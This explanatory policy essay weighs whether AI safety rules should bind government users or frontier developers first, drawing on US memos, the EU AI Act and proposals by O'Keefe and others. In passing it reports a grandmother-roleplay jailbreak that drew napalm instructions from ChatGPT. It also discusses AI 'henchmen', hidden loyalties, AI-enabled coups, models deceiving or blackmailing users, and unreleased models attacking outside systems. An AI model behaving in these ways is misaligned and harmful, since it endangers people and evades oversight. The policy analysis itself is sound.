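# Should AI Safety Rules Bind Government Users or Private Developers First?

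## State deployers, private developers and what it means to regulate one first

Governments use artificial intelligence for tasks such as detecting fraud, translating documents and helping decide who qualifies for public money. They also regulate the companies that build it. Safety rules can therefore apply to public agencies, private companies or both. The government-first view is that binding rules should apply to agencies before private developers. The developer-first view is that they should apply first to the companies that train the most capable models.

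The order matters because limited legislative time, political support and technical staff make it hard for a government to regulate both groups at once.

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*). A House draft called the Great American AI Act included a provision to preempt, or displace, state law. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026), the provision was too broad for most Democrats and all but ended the draft's chances in this Congress. By September, Senate negotiators had a draft that would place a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. It would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), so it probably faces the same fight. This Congress therefore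 seems unlikely to pass two AI statutes, one for agencies and one for companies.

Technical staff are scarcer still. The main federal office for testing advanced models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its budget this year is about $15 million. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimated that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything the Trump administration's AI Action Plan assigns to it, and $26 million for the bare minimum. According to Transformer, Britain's equivalent has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. A House bill would raise CAISI's budget only to $20 million, because a procedural rule stops its sponsors from going higher.

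Europe has more people on the job and still seems short of them. The European Commission's AI Office employs more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, as Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, reported from a parliamentary answer. The think tank Pour Demain judged the office's projected staffing inadequate. It recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone, a figure cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

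### The two targets

A state deployer is a government body that uses an AI system in its own work, whether it built the system or bought it. "State" here means government in general, including national ministries, city police forces and armies as well as the fifty American states. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), usually called M-25-21, is the main American instruction to federal agencies. It applies to AI that agencies develop, use or acquire, including through others acting for them. Russell Vought directs the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). M-25-21 excludes AI that forms part of a national security system, so although an army running AI inside a weapon is a state deployer, the memo does not cover that use.

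A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) estimate that the United States has five to ten, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce its systems.

A law can define whom it regulates by model or by company. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, roughly took the model approach. It applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, and an amendment added a minimum training cost of $100 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that training compute is a poor and worsening guide to what a model can do. Their main example is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but would almost certainly have fallen below the bill's threshold. They would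 rather have a law pick out companies, for instance by yearly spending on AI research. That avoids arguing over each model, and it also covers company practices that don't depend on any one model's properties, such as guarding against sabotage by insiders.

These two definitions leave out many organizations, including banks that use AI to score loans (private deployers) and national laboratories that train their own models (state developers). They also leave out small firms that sell face recognition to the police, which are private developers but not frontier developers. This last omission matters for the argument because Ball and Ramakrishnan expressly exclude narrow systems such as face recognition and insurance-claims software. A law based on their plan could bind every leading AI company without covering the firm that supplies a police force's face-matching tool.

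Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale, such as mass casualties, loss of human control over AI, or an illegitimate seizure of state power. SB 1047 offered one legal version, "critical harms," which Ball and Ramakrishnan summarize as certain kinds of outcomes that cause mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. This definition suits an engineered disease or an attack on a power grid reasonably well, but it fits a seizure of power badly because a coup can kill few people and destroy little property.

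### One model in a benefits office

State deployers and private developers often handle the same system. Suppose a frontier developer trains a general-purpose model and sells access to it. A contractor builds a claims tool around the model, and a benefits agency buys the tool to flag disability claims that look fraudulent and recommend which payments to stop. The developer chose the model's training data, tested it before release and decided which requests it should refuse. The agency decides which claims go through the tool, whether a caseworker reads the file before a payment stops, and how a claimant can appeal.

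Under M-25-21, the agency should presume that this is high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights, safety or access to services. M-25-21 lists such uses, including deciding whether someone stays eligible for benefits and detecting fraud against government services. The agency must therefore test the tool before using it. It may well have no access to the model's code or training data, in which case M-25-21 allows it to query the service and study the outputs, or to give the vendor evaluation data and receive the results.

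Tests of that sort could reveal that the tool flags far too many claimants with a particular illness, but they are much less likely to reveal whether the same model would help someone else carry out a cyberattack on a hospital. A benefits agency has no particular reason to look for that. The developer could make the model useless to hackers without helping a claimant whose payment stopped before anyone read the file. Each party controls things the other cannot fix. A rule on one can still help a little with the other's problem (an agency can refuse to buy a badly tested model, for example), but it does not replace a rule on the other.

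### What "first" can mean

Regulating one group first most plainly means regulating it earlier. By that measure, the US federal government has started with government users. OMB has had instructions on agencies' AI in place since 2024, while Congress has passed no comprehensive statute on developers. The European Union has mostly started with developers. Under its AI Act, duties for providers of general-purpose models applied from August 2025. The Act's rules for high-risk systems, which cover many sensitive government uses, were due a year later. The Union has since postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into safety-regulated products, as McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up* records. The postponement widened the gap from one year to more than two, so a fair part of Europe's developer-first order comes from delay.

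Regulating one group "first" can also mean regulating it more strictly. Both groups might come under rules on the same day, with heavier penalties, fewer exemptions or closer inspection for one of them. Someone can approve of agencies getting rules early and still want the strictest rules for developers.

Regulating one group first can also mean giving it priority for scarce enforcement staff. Two laws may be equally strict as written while the few people able to test a model spend nearly all their time on one of them. CAISI is an example, although it evaluates models and has no power to punish anyone. IFP's list of questions for CAISI to answer includes whether a model gives real help to someone developing a bioweapon, and whether agencies can safely deploy a given system and with what safeguards. In March 2026 NIST announced that CAISI would help the General Services Administration (GSA),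 the government's central purchasing agency, evaluate AI on USAi, a platform through which federal agencies try out and adopt models. About a third of CAISI's budget this year comes from a loan whose original purpose, IFP notes, included "secure and effective adoption of AI across the federal government".

People who seem to disagree about whom to regulate first sometimes mean different things by "first". An official might say that rules should bind agencies first, because the White House can bind them this month. A biosecurity researcher might answer that developers should come first, because an engineered pandemic is far worse than a wrongly stopped payment. The official is talking about timing and the researcher about strictness. Both could accept a plan in which agencies get an instruction now and developers get a tougher statute whenever Congress can pass one. An instruction to agencies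 takes no floor time in Congress, so the two steps need not compete unless the government-first side also wants its rules in a statute.

The conflict over staff is harder to dismiss. An evaluator who spends the week checking an agency's chatbot can't spend it on an unreleased frontier model. More funding would ease this, but hiring experienced evaluators would still take time. Even Ball and Ramakrishnan, who want a law on frontier developers, warn of the government's "dearth of technical expertise".

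### Instruction, statute and contract

Much also depends on the legal tool. Prabhakar and colleagues argue that policy instruments "cannot be treated as interchangeable", because two documents can describe the same good practice while only one creates a duty to follow it. Three tools matter most here, and they differ in who can enforce them and who can revoke them.

An executive instruction, such as M-25-21, is an order from the top of the executive branch to the agencies beneath it. Each agency's chief AI officer oversees compliance, and OMB can call for reports. Vought states in a footnote that the memorandum creates no rights or obligations for the public, so the claimant in the benefits example cannot sue the agency for skipping a test that M-25-21 requires, though the claimant may have other laws to rely on.

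A president can issue and withdraw such instructions alone. In January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which had directed federal action on AI safety. That April, Vought replaced the Biden administration's memorandum on agencies' use of AI with his own. Congress has some control, since a 2020 statute required OMB to issue a memorandum of this kind, but each administration has written its own.

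A legislature passes a statute, which can bind companies that have no dealings with the government. The enforcer is normally someone other than the party under the duty, such as a regulator, an attorney general or a court. In Europe the enforcer is chiefly the Commission. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and access to models, order corrections and fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A statute is harder to undo than an instruction because a new leader has to win a vote to change it. It can still change, as the postponed European rules show, and Prabhakar and colleagues add that a statute may create a duty but leave its practical operation to later rules. Statutes can also bind government bodies. The AI Act's transparency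 duties apply to public authorities as well as businesses, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

A contract condition binds a company because the company agreed to it in order to make a sale. GSA issued one for purchases of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, effective 19 October 2026. The government enforces the condition as the customer and can stop using the model at any time. A supplier must report a material violation within 72 hours to the contracting officer, the official in charge of the purchase, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A developer that does not want the terms can choose not to sell to the government. The condition is also easy to withdraw because GSA adopted it as a departure from its own purchasing regulations. It stands until GSA rescinds it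 or writes it into formal rules, according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

The American executive branch can also act on developers by using powers that Congress granted for other purposes. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, with CAISI only peripherally involved, Transformer reported. The table below lists standing rules, so it omits this decision about particular models.

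### Who must comply in December 2026

| Jurisdiction | Who must comply | Kind of rule | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal agencies, except for national security systems | Executive instruction (M-25-21) | OMB and the agencies themselves |
| United States | Frontier developers | State statute, chiefly California's SB 53; no comprehensive federal statute | State authorities |
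| United States | Companies selling large language models under GSA contracts | Contract condition | The government as customer |
| European Union | Providers of general-purpose models | Statute (AI Act) | The Commission's AI Office |
| European Union | Public authorities and companies using AI to deal with the public | Statute (AI Act, transparency duties) | National authorities and the AI Office |
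| European Union | Public and private deployers of high-risk systems | Statute (AI Act), not yet in application | Nobody before 2 December 2027 |

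## The case for regulating government use first

Since 2024, a free-market policy analyst, a New Zealand law lecturer and the research director of an AI law institute have all argued for regulating government use first. They would write quite different rules, but they all worry about coercive power. A government can do more harm than a company that sells a bad product, because it can jail people, stop their income or refuse them a visa. People can't switch governments the way they switch banks, and suing a government is usually harder than suing a company. If AI makes coercion cheaper and faster, they argue, the first rules should bind governments, which have the most power to abuse the technology.

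### Limited government

Clyde Wayne Crews works on regulation at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. In spring 2024, a week after the Biden administration issued its memorandum on agencies' use of AI, he published a model bill in Forbes and summarized it in the institute's *This model AI legislation would regulate government instead of the private sector*. The bill would forbid the government to fund private AI projects, limit what agencies may use AI for, and protect civil liberties and privacy against agencies that misuse it. Crews called it "An AI Bill of Rights", partly to reclaim the phrase from the federal government, which had used it to promote regulation.

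Crews groups the funding ban, which restrains the government as an investor, with limits on its use of AI because he thinks subsidies and partnerships let officials steer a young industry. He calls federal funding perhaps the most important consideration of all. He had already written, in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Careful*, that "Job One is to discipline AI's would-be regulators". So he wants rules for government "instead" of rules for developers, not as a first step toward them.

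He would leave companies alone because private AI is already "subject to liability and lawsuit", and because an industry that depends on trust has to deal with deepfakes (fabricated images, audio or video) whether or not Congress acts.

Crews's contrast between government and companies is well supported on the government side but weaker on the company side. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Law-Following AI* that immunity rules often protect American officials, especially federal ones, from damages suits. They also warn that lawsuits may not deter a company that could never pay the damages. A catastrophe is the most likely source of damages that large. The need to keep customers' trust is a limited restraint too, because the person shown in a deepfake is usually not a customer of the company whose model made it. Crews's argument works best for ordinary harms, where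 the victim can identify the company responsible and the company can pay.

### Public power and the people subject to it

Benjamin Liu, in *Now's our chance to lead on AI regulation* (May 2025), would also regulate government use first, but he doesn't share Crews's hostility to public AI. Liu, who teaches at the University of Auckland Business School, thinks New Zealand's privacy and human rights acts can deal with most harms from private AI. The state worries him more because AI "supercharges state power" through mass surveillance, predictive policing and automated decisions, while public law is still written for human officials. New Zealand's tax department already had more than 30 AI applications when he wrote. He would let the state keep using AI but require every agency to disclose its algorithms and the data behind them, apart from personal or sensitive data, and to buy only from vendors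 who accept full transparency.

Liu describes two cases of government use. In Wisconsin in 2016, a defendant lost an appeal after a judge had used a proprietary risk score at sentencing, although the defendant could not examine how the software worked. In 2017, New Zealand's public accident insurer, ACC, was criticized for secretly using a predictive tool to sort claims. The defendant could not choose another court, whereas a borrower who dislikes a bank's scoring can, at least in principle, try another bank.

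This is a good reason for strict rules on the state, but it doesn't show that rules for developers can wait. Developers' AI can also harm people who never opted in to using it, such as the victims of an epidemic started by a terrorist who used AI to design the pathogen.

Governments mostly do not hold themselves to the higher standard that Liu wants. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence. In each of 135 countries and territories, a researcher completed a survey of up to 382 questions on laws, policies, government programs and civil society. The researchers used public evidence from November 2023 to September 2025, and a separate team reviewed their answers. The Index tracks what governments have adopted and whether there is evidence that they carry it out. It does not test AI systems or rate companies.

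Adams and colleagues found that 58 percent of countries had some framework on AI transparency, meaning a law, policy or strategy, binding or not. This was the highest share among the 17 policy topics they covered. The lowest, 18 percent, was for frameworks that require governments to disclose their own algorithmic systems. Only 26 percent had a framework for fair and accountable purchasing of AI. The researchers also found credible evidence in 35 countries that the government had used AI in ways that pose unacceptable risks to rights or democracy. More than half of this involved mass biometric surveillance, such as face recognition in public places. Adams and colleagues conclude that states treat AI as something to regulate in the market and neglect to account for their own use. They want a higher standard for the public sector "because it exercises public power".

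The gap between 58 and 18 percent probably exaggerates the double standard. Transparency is a broad topic that a national strategy can cover in a few lines, whereas disclosing government systems is one specific duty. Adams and colleagues also found no evidence of implementation for 60 percent of the transparency frameworks, which leaves about 31 countries acting on AI transparency in general, compared with at most about 24 acting on disclosure of their own systems. The Index also has no matching count of misuse by companies, so it can't be used to show that states misuse AI more than firms do. Adams and colleagues add that open countries may look worse because researchers can find more evidence there.

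For many of these countries, regulating their own use first is also more practical. Robert Opp of the UN Development Programme writes in a foreword to the Index that most governments deal with AI primarily as adopters. A country with no frontier developer may have little leverage over foreign ones, but it can still set rules for its own welfare ministry. Colombia's attorney general's and ombudsman's offices took roughly this approach in September 2025 with a binding directive that requires public bodies to publish the purpose, data and developer of the algorithmic systems they use.

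### Human staff as a check

Cullen O'Keefe, research director of the Institute for Law & AI, builds a longer argument on Liu's remark that public law assumes human officials. In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, O'Keefe (2026) observes that a president can act only through other people. Soldiers and civil servants have their own values and a duty to obey the law. They also lack many of the president's legal protections, so they may go to prison for carrying out a criminal order. A president who wants something illegal done therefore has to find enough people willing to do it, and anyone who refuses or tells a reporter makes the plan harder to carry out.

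An AI system built to obey removes that obstacle. The threat of prosecution or a ruined career would not deter it, and it can hide its tracks. It could also do more damage than one corrupt employee, because a single system might eventually do the work of an entire bureaucracy.

O'Keefe and colleagues use the term "AI henchman" for an AI agent that obeys the law only when breaking it might get its boss into trouble. An AI agent is software that carries out tasks on a computer as a person would. In their example of the danger, a state prisoner needs daily medicine to avoid permanent damage to their eyesight. After the prisoner is rude to a guard, the warden forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. Today the prisoner could sue the warden under a federal civil rights statute, and the state would probably pay. If an AI system ran the prison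 and did the same thing, the prisoner couldn't sue the software, because the statute covers only a "person". The medical staff wouldn't be liable because they believed the note, and the state itself has immunity, so nobody would owe the prisoner compensation.

The example assumes a state with unusually strong immunity from lawsuits. Legislators could let victims sue the government directly, as O'Keefe and colleagues suggest for federal AI. Such a law would get the prisoner some money, but there would still be no warden who might have refused to forge the note.

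It is hard to know how much abuse human staff prevent. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered the Justice Department to fire the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy refused and left office, and the next official in line carried out the order. But the two refusals helped turn the firing into a public scandal, and the administration had to appoint a new prosecutor within two weeks. An obedient AI system would have carried out the order, so there would have been no refusal to provoke that reaction.

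### Coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) takes the argument to its extreme. People who seize power illegally have always needed soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and AI could remove that need in several ways. A head of state could fill the army and the bureaucracy with AI systems openly loyal to one person. Someone could give a hidden loyalty to a system that otherwise appears to obey the law. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan, persuade and hack far better than anyone trying to stop them.

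Only the risk of an army of AI systems openly loyal to a leader clearly supports regulating government use first. A model could acquire a hidden loyalty while its developer is training it, before any agency sees it. Exclusive access may also begin at the developer, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar include the heads of AI companies among the people who might attempt a coup. If the rules covered only agencies, an army could end up using models whose loyalties nobody had checked at the developer.

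An openly loyal AI army also requires a government to hand over much of its military and police work to AI, and none has gone that far. This is more a reason to make rules early than a reason not to, because once such systems are in place, the people with the power to remove them will be the people they serve.

### Law-following AI

O'Keefe and colleagues propose "law-following AI", meaning agents that are loyal to their users but refuse illegal orders and illegal methods. Greater obedience would not achieve this, because a perfectly obedient agent would break the law if ordered to. They also do not want programmers to translate statutes into code, since frontier models can already read and reason about laws in ordinary language. An agent would have to reach a minimum score on a test of whether it follows the law before an agency could use it in a sensitive role. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan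 (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, add that agents should follow the law "even when instructed not to".

They explicitly consider rules for government agents more urgent than rules for private ones, and they are most enthusiastic about testing before deployment in government roles. Lawsuits deter governments weakly, as the prison example suggests, while a badly designed licensing regime for private AI could damage innovation and personal liberty. But they don't rule out duties for developers, such as disclosing which laws their agents follow. Ramakrishnan also co-wrote the proposal, described earlier, to regulate frontier developers as companies, so he evidently sees no conflict between the two approaches.

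The hardest problem is deciding whose interpretation of the law an AI agent should follow. A president can issue interpretations that bind the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require AI that would sometimes refuse to follow them. An agent that defers to the president's interpretation of the law may end up just following the president. But if agents defer to courts, a single judge might change the behavior of every government AI agent at once. To avoid that, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving such disputes to panels of judges chosen at random from around the country.

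Existing law may also be a poor fit for machines. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) raises the problem of actions that are harmless when a person takes them but harmful at an AI system's speed or scale. Scholars at a 2025 workshop hosted by the Institute for Law & AI also discussed the risks of "perfect enforcement" (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, 2026). Many laws are bearable partly because police catch few of the people who break them. An AI agent could obey every law and still make life much worse by enforcing all of them against everyone.

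### Congressional approval for the riskiest uses

By 2026 O'Keefe had concluded that law-following AI was not enough. He writes that the law will always have gaps and that clever AI will be good at finding them. He asks readers to imagine a system that merges material the government collected lawfully, including purchased data, the open internet, intelligence, public camera footage and records such as mortgage applications. The system searches it for possible crimes, obtains warrants to learn more and decides whether to recommend prosecution.

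A government that used AI to search for crimes would probably find thousands that nobody had noticed. It could also aim the searches at political opponents and spare its friends. Each search might be legal on its own, and few defendants manage to prove that prosecutors singled them out.

O'Keefe's answer borrows from the Senate's power to confirm senior officials. If one AI system can do nearly all the work of a department, its design matters at least as much as who runs the department. Here is how his plan would apply to the crime-search system:

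1. Congress lists "Protected Use Cases", the areas of government where it wants a say over AI. O'Keefe's candidates include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments. The crime-search system would fall under several of these.
2. A statute bans AI in those areas unless Congress has specifically allowed it. The Posse Comitatus Act already works this way for soldiers, who may not enforce domestic law without express permission from Congress or the Constitution.
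3. The same statute exempts testing and development, so the Justice Department could build the crime-search system and try it out, but not open real cases with it. Congress pays generously for prototypes, because vendors might otherwise stay away from a product that it could reject.
4. The president sends Congress a detailed proposal. It names the models and safeguards, gives the test results, and sets out who may use the system, for what purposes, and which later changes are allowed.
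5. After negotiation, Congress votes on an ordinary bill that approves this one system. It can attach an expiry date, demand regular reports, or provide that the approval lapses if the department ignores a safeguard.
6. Federal employees who willfully use an unapproved system face civil and criminal penalties, and so do vendors who willfully help them. O'Keefe compares this with the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend money that Congress has not granted.

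O'Keefe's ban would mainly change what happens when Congress does nothing. The executive can usually go ahead now, but under the ban the system would stay off until Congress approved it. The plan would also restore people who can refuse, though they would be members of Congress and could mostly refuse only once, before deployment.

The criminal penalties are a weaker safeguard than they look. The Justice Department, which answers to the president, would bring the prosecutions, and the president can pardon federal crimes. The penalties would therefore deter an official acting alone much more than one acting on the president's orders.

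The plan also leaves a gap in coverage. O'Keefe suggests that Congress approve "so-called narrow AI systems" in advance because they are unlikely to replace civil servants on a destabilizing scale, though he admits that they carry serious risks. Face recognition is narrow by most definitions, and mass biometric surveillance made up more than half of the government misuse that Adams and colleagues found. Someone concerned mainly with rights would rank face recognition among the systems that most need a vote in Congress.

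Supporters of government-first rules would also disagree about spending. O'Keefe wants Congress to fund prototypes generously so that vendors will take part. Crews's bill would probably forbid much of that spending.

### Is Congress up to it?

O'Keefe's plan would have Congress judge the safety of individual AI systems. He says perhaps the most compelling objection is that Congress is unpopular, gridlocked and short of technical knowledge. He replies in part that judging one finished system is much easier than writing rules in advance for every possible one. He also points to precedent. Early Congresses controlled military spending down to soldiers' daily rations, and today's Congress is still closely involved in major defense purchases.

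To give Congress the knowledge it lacks, O'Keefe proposes a Congressional AI Research Office with separate majority and minority staffs and some shared nonpartisan experts. It would have secure computers for classified proposals and let members try prototypes themselves. Congress once had a similar office, the Office of Technology Assessment, but later defunded it. O'Keefe does not want Congress to depend on CAISI, which belongs to the executive branch. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* also warns that when the executive evaluates models, it judges them against its own baseline, and that a lab with government business at stake has an incentive to anticipate what the evaluators want.

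A research office would help inform Congress but wouldn't ease its gridlock, and O'Keefe concedes that new resources alone are unlikely to get Congress to act. His comparison with confirmations also makes approval sound easier than it would be. A nominee needs only a simple majority in the Senate, while an ordinary bill has to pass both chambers and usually needs 60 of the 100 Senate votes to get past a filibuster. A fast-track procedure could fix that, but O'Keefe doesn't propose one. The new office would also have to hire from the same small pool of evaluators that CAISI draws on.

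### Would an executive bind itself?

Presidents readily bind the agencies below them, as in M-25-21, though whether agencies have followed such instructions is a separate question. Binding the president is harder. M-25-21 can be revoked, and its national security exemption covers the systems that matter most for a coup.

O'Keefe agrees that relying on the executive's good faith would be unwise, so he turns to Congress. But the ban would still need the president's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto, and he doesn't explain how to get either.

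Congress can sometimes get a president to accept limits on executive power. In 1978, after Congress had spent years exposing illegal surveillance, President Carter signed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which made the executive go to a special court for many kinds of national security wiretap. Congress can also attach limits to a defense or spending bill that a president would find hard to veto. Both routes are easier before an administration depends on the AI systems being regulated, so the difficulty of getting a president's agreement is partly a reason to start early.

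### Would the rules slow useful AI?

O'Keefe and colleagues call this perhaps the most significant objection to testing AI agents before government use, and they leave a detailed answer to later work. They are skeptical of a general ban on AI agents in government because citizens would miss out on better services and the government might fall behind foreign rivals. They also expect that humans will need trusted AI to supervise untrusted AI, so an agency without good AI of its own may be unable to oversee private developers. Overly strict government-first rules could therefore make later rules on developers harder to enforce.

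O'Keefe's later plan limits the burden by exempting most of the government from needing a congressional vote. For the protected areas, he suggests that Congress approve routine changes in advance, such as maintenance, better interfaces and stronger cybersecurity. He doesn't say whether a department could switch to a newer model, and frontier developers release new ones several times a year. If every switch needed a vote, the crime-search system might run for years on an outdated model, but without any such votes, a department could end up using a different system from the one Congress approved.

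## The case for regulating frontier developers first

By the time Congress voted on a government AI system under O'Keefe's plan, a company would already have trained and tested the underlying model, and probably used it on its own code. Supporters of developer-first rules worry most about this earlier period because they think a dangerous model could do harm, or reach people who would misuse it, before any agency can buy it.

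Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made an early and detailed version of the argument in *Frontier AI Regulation*. The 24 authors worked at universities, think tanks and companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. O'Keefe, then at OpenAI, was one of the six lead authors. The group wanted special rules for general-purpose models that might have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. They described three problems with such models.

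The "unexpected capabilities problem" is that nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. Overall performance tends to improve smoothly with more computing power and data, but particular skills, such as answering questions in Farsi, have sometimes appeared suddenly. People discover other skills only after release. Researchers had used GPT-3 for nine months before anyone discovered how much better it did when told to "think step-by-step" (Anderljung and Korinek, 2024).

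The "deployment safety problem" is that a developer may know that a model has a dangerous ability and still fail to stop users from accessing it. In April 2023, a user got ChatGPT to explain how to make napalm by asking it to play the user's dead grandmother telling a bedtime story.

The "proliferation problem" is that models are expensive to train but cheap to copy. In February 2023, Meta let researchers apply for access to its LLaMA model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Within a week, users had posted the weights on public websites.

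Because of these problems, Anderljung and colleagues doubted that rules for easily identifiable users in a few sensitive sectors would be enough. A rule for hospitals and police forces does nothing about a criminal who finds an unexpected ability in a leaked model. They proposed three building blocks instead:

- **Standards:** Experts from companies, universities and civil society agree on what safe development involves, including risk assessments and outside testing.
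- **Visibility:** Companies report to regulators on what they are building, and the law protects employees who report dangers.
- **Compliance:** An authority makes companies meet the standards, using anything from certification and fines to licenses.

Developers might need a license to release a model, and perhaps to develop one, since thieves can steal a model before its release. Anderljung and colleagues compared a development license to the special certificate that experimental aircraft need before testing. But they thought licensing might be excessive for the models of 2023.

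The idea has since gained support. Three American states have passed laws on frontier developers' safety plans, according to ARI (2026). The heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all back independent testing (Constantin, 2026, *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*). However, their support adds to suspicion that such rules would favor incumbents.

### From training to a duty on developers

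The argument can be set out like this:

1. A model's dangerous abilities arise mostly while its developer is training it.
2. Only a few companies can train the most capable models.
3. A model can cause harm before any customer uses it.
4. Only the developer can see what causes the danger and fix it.
5. Rules against catastrophic risk should therefore bind those developers first.

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, is an example of dangerous abilities arising in training. Anthropic didn't train it on security tasks, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. The skills came from general training in coding, reasoning and acting autonomously. A rule that covered only models built for hacking would not have applied to it.

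But customers can also add abilities to a model. They can fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data, or connect it to other software. A police force that links an ordinary model to its camera network has created a surveillance system that the developer did not build.

The evidence for harm before release is stronger. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) explains that companies use their newest models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) gives several reasons why internal use can be riskier than public use. Staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Some internal systems may also be able to change the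 company's code or start new training runs. If something goes wrong, there are no outside users to notice and complain.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that a model can be dangerous even when nobody is using it, because someone might steal the weights. In 2026, unreleased models attacked outside computer systems during testing. In response, *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) called for regulating testing itself. Rules for government agencies can't prevent such thefts or attacks, because no agency is involved yet.

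Rules for developers that apply only on release can also miss systems that companies use internally. Kwon and Casper found that one bill in Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, had no way to enforce its rules on systems used only inside a company. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, said in a post quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that release is "no longer the important barrier for harm".

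Outsiders find many problems, as the napalm user did, so the claim that only the developer can see and fix the cause is too strong. Most of the expertise is inside the companies today, but an opinion piece in Fortune (2026) argues that a law requiring independent checks would build up more of it outside.

Developers have access that outsiders lack. To find out where Gemini's safety-relevant behavior came from, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind took a version from an early stage of training and applied only the next stage to it. Most of the behavior seemed to come from those two stages rather than the later reinforcement learning, though the researchers warn that this may not hold for other models. A customer with only the finished product couldn't have run that experiment or changed the training afterwards. A more accurate version of the premise is that others can often detect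 a problem, but usually only the developer can fix it at the source.

### Regulating the company

Anderljung and colleagues admitted that their definition of frontier AI was too imprecise for a statute. A law needs a trigger, the condition that brings someone under it. The trigger can be based on the model, such as its training compute, on the entity, such as a company's spending, or on what someone does with AI. M-25-21 has a use-based trigger, since its strictest duties apply to high-impact uses.

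Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording for an entity-based law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration and leave open what a covered company would have to do. The requirements could be as light as publishing its safety tests or as heavy as the constant inspections that nuclear plants undergo.

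Besides the objection about small but capable models, they argue that it isn't clear what computing power a threshold should count. It could include or exclude the power lost when a training run fails and the company restarts it from an earlier point, or the power used to generate artificial training data. Companies would have an incentive to pick whichever answer kept them under the threshold. Many models also do better when they have more time to think about each question, which a limit on training doesn't measure.

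Models can also be dangerous in combination. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with two models, a highly capable agent without dangerous biological knowledge and a much weaker model with some. Together they could be far more dangerous than either alone, and the risk would depend on how well the company keeps them apart.

If the rules covered only models that had shown a dangerous ability, a company could avoid regulation by not looking for one.

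Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, so much of the law regulates banks as institutions. By contrast, a drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, extended the argument in June 2026 in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*. Future models may change every day and differ from user to user, which would make a law with duties for each "new model" very hard to apply. Under an entity-based law, the company could report regularly on everything it is training, storing or running, and again before any especially risky decision.

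A spending threshold also has problems. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that most risks vary continuously while thresholds draw a sharp line, and this applies to spending as much as to computing power. A company might also split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labor law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in such a small industry.

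Supporters of regulating developers first have two main objections to use-based rules. The first is that users can rarely detect a model's hidden tendency to deceive and may be its victims, so it makes little sense to expect them to prevent harms such as a model blackmailing them. The second is the burden these rules place on users. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required impact assessments for AI that affects decisions such as hiring. On a plain reading, a business that advertised a job on social media might have needed one, because the site's algorithm affects who sees the advertisement.

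The first objection applies to government-first rules as much as to any other rules on use, but the second mostly doesn't, because an instruction to federal agencies creates no paperwork for a shop in Texas.

### An example with three triggers

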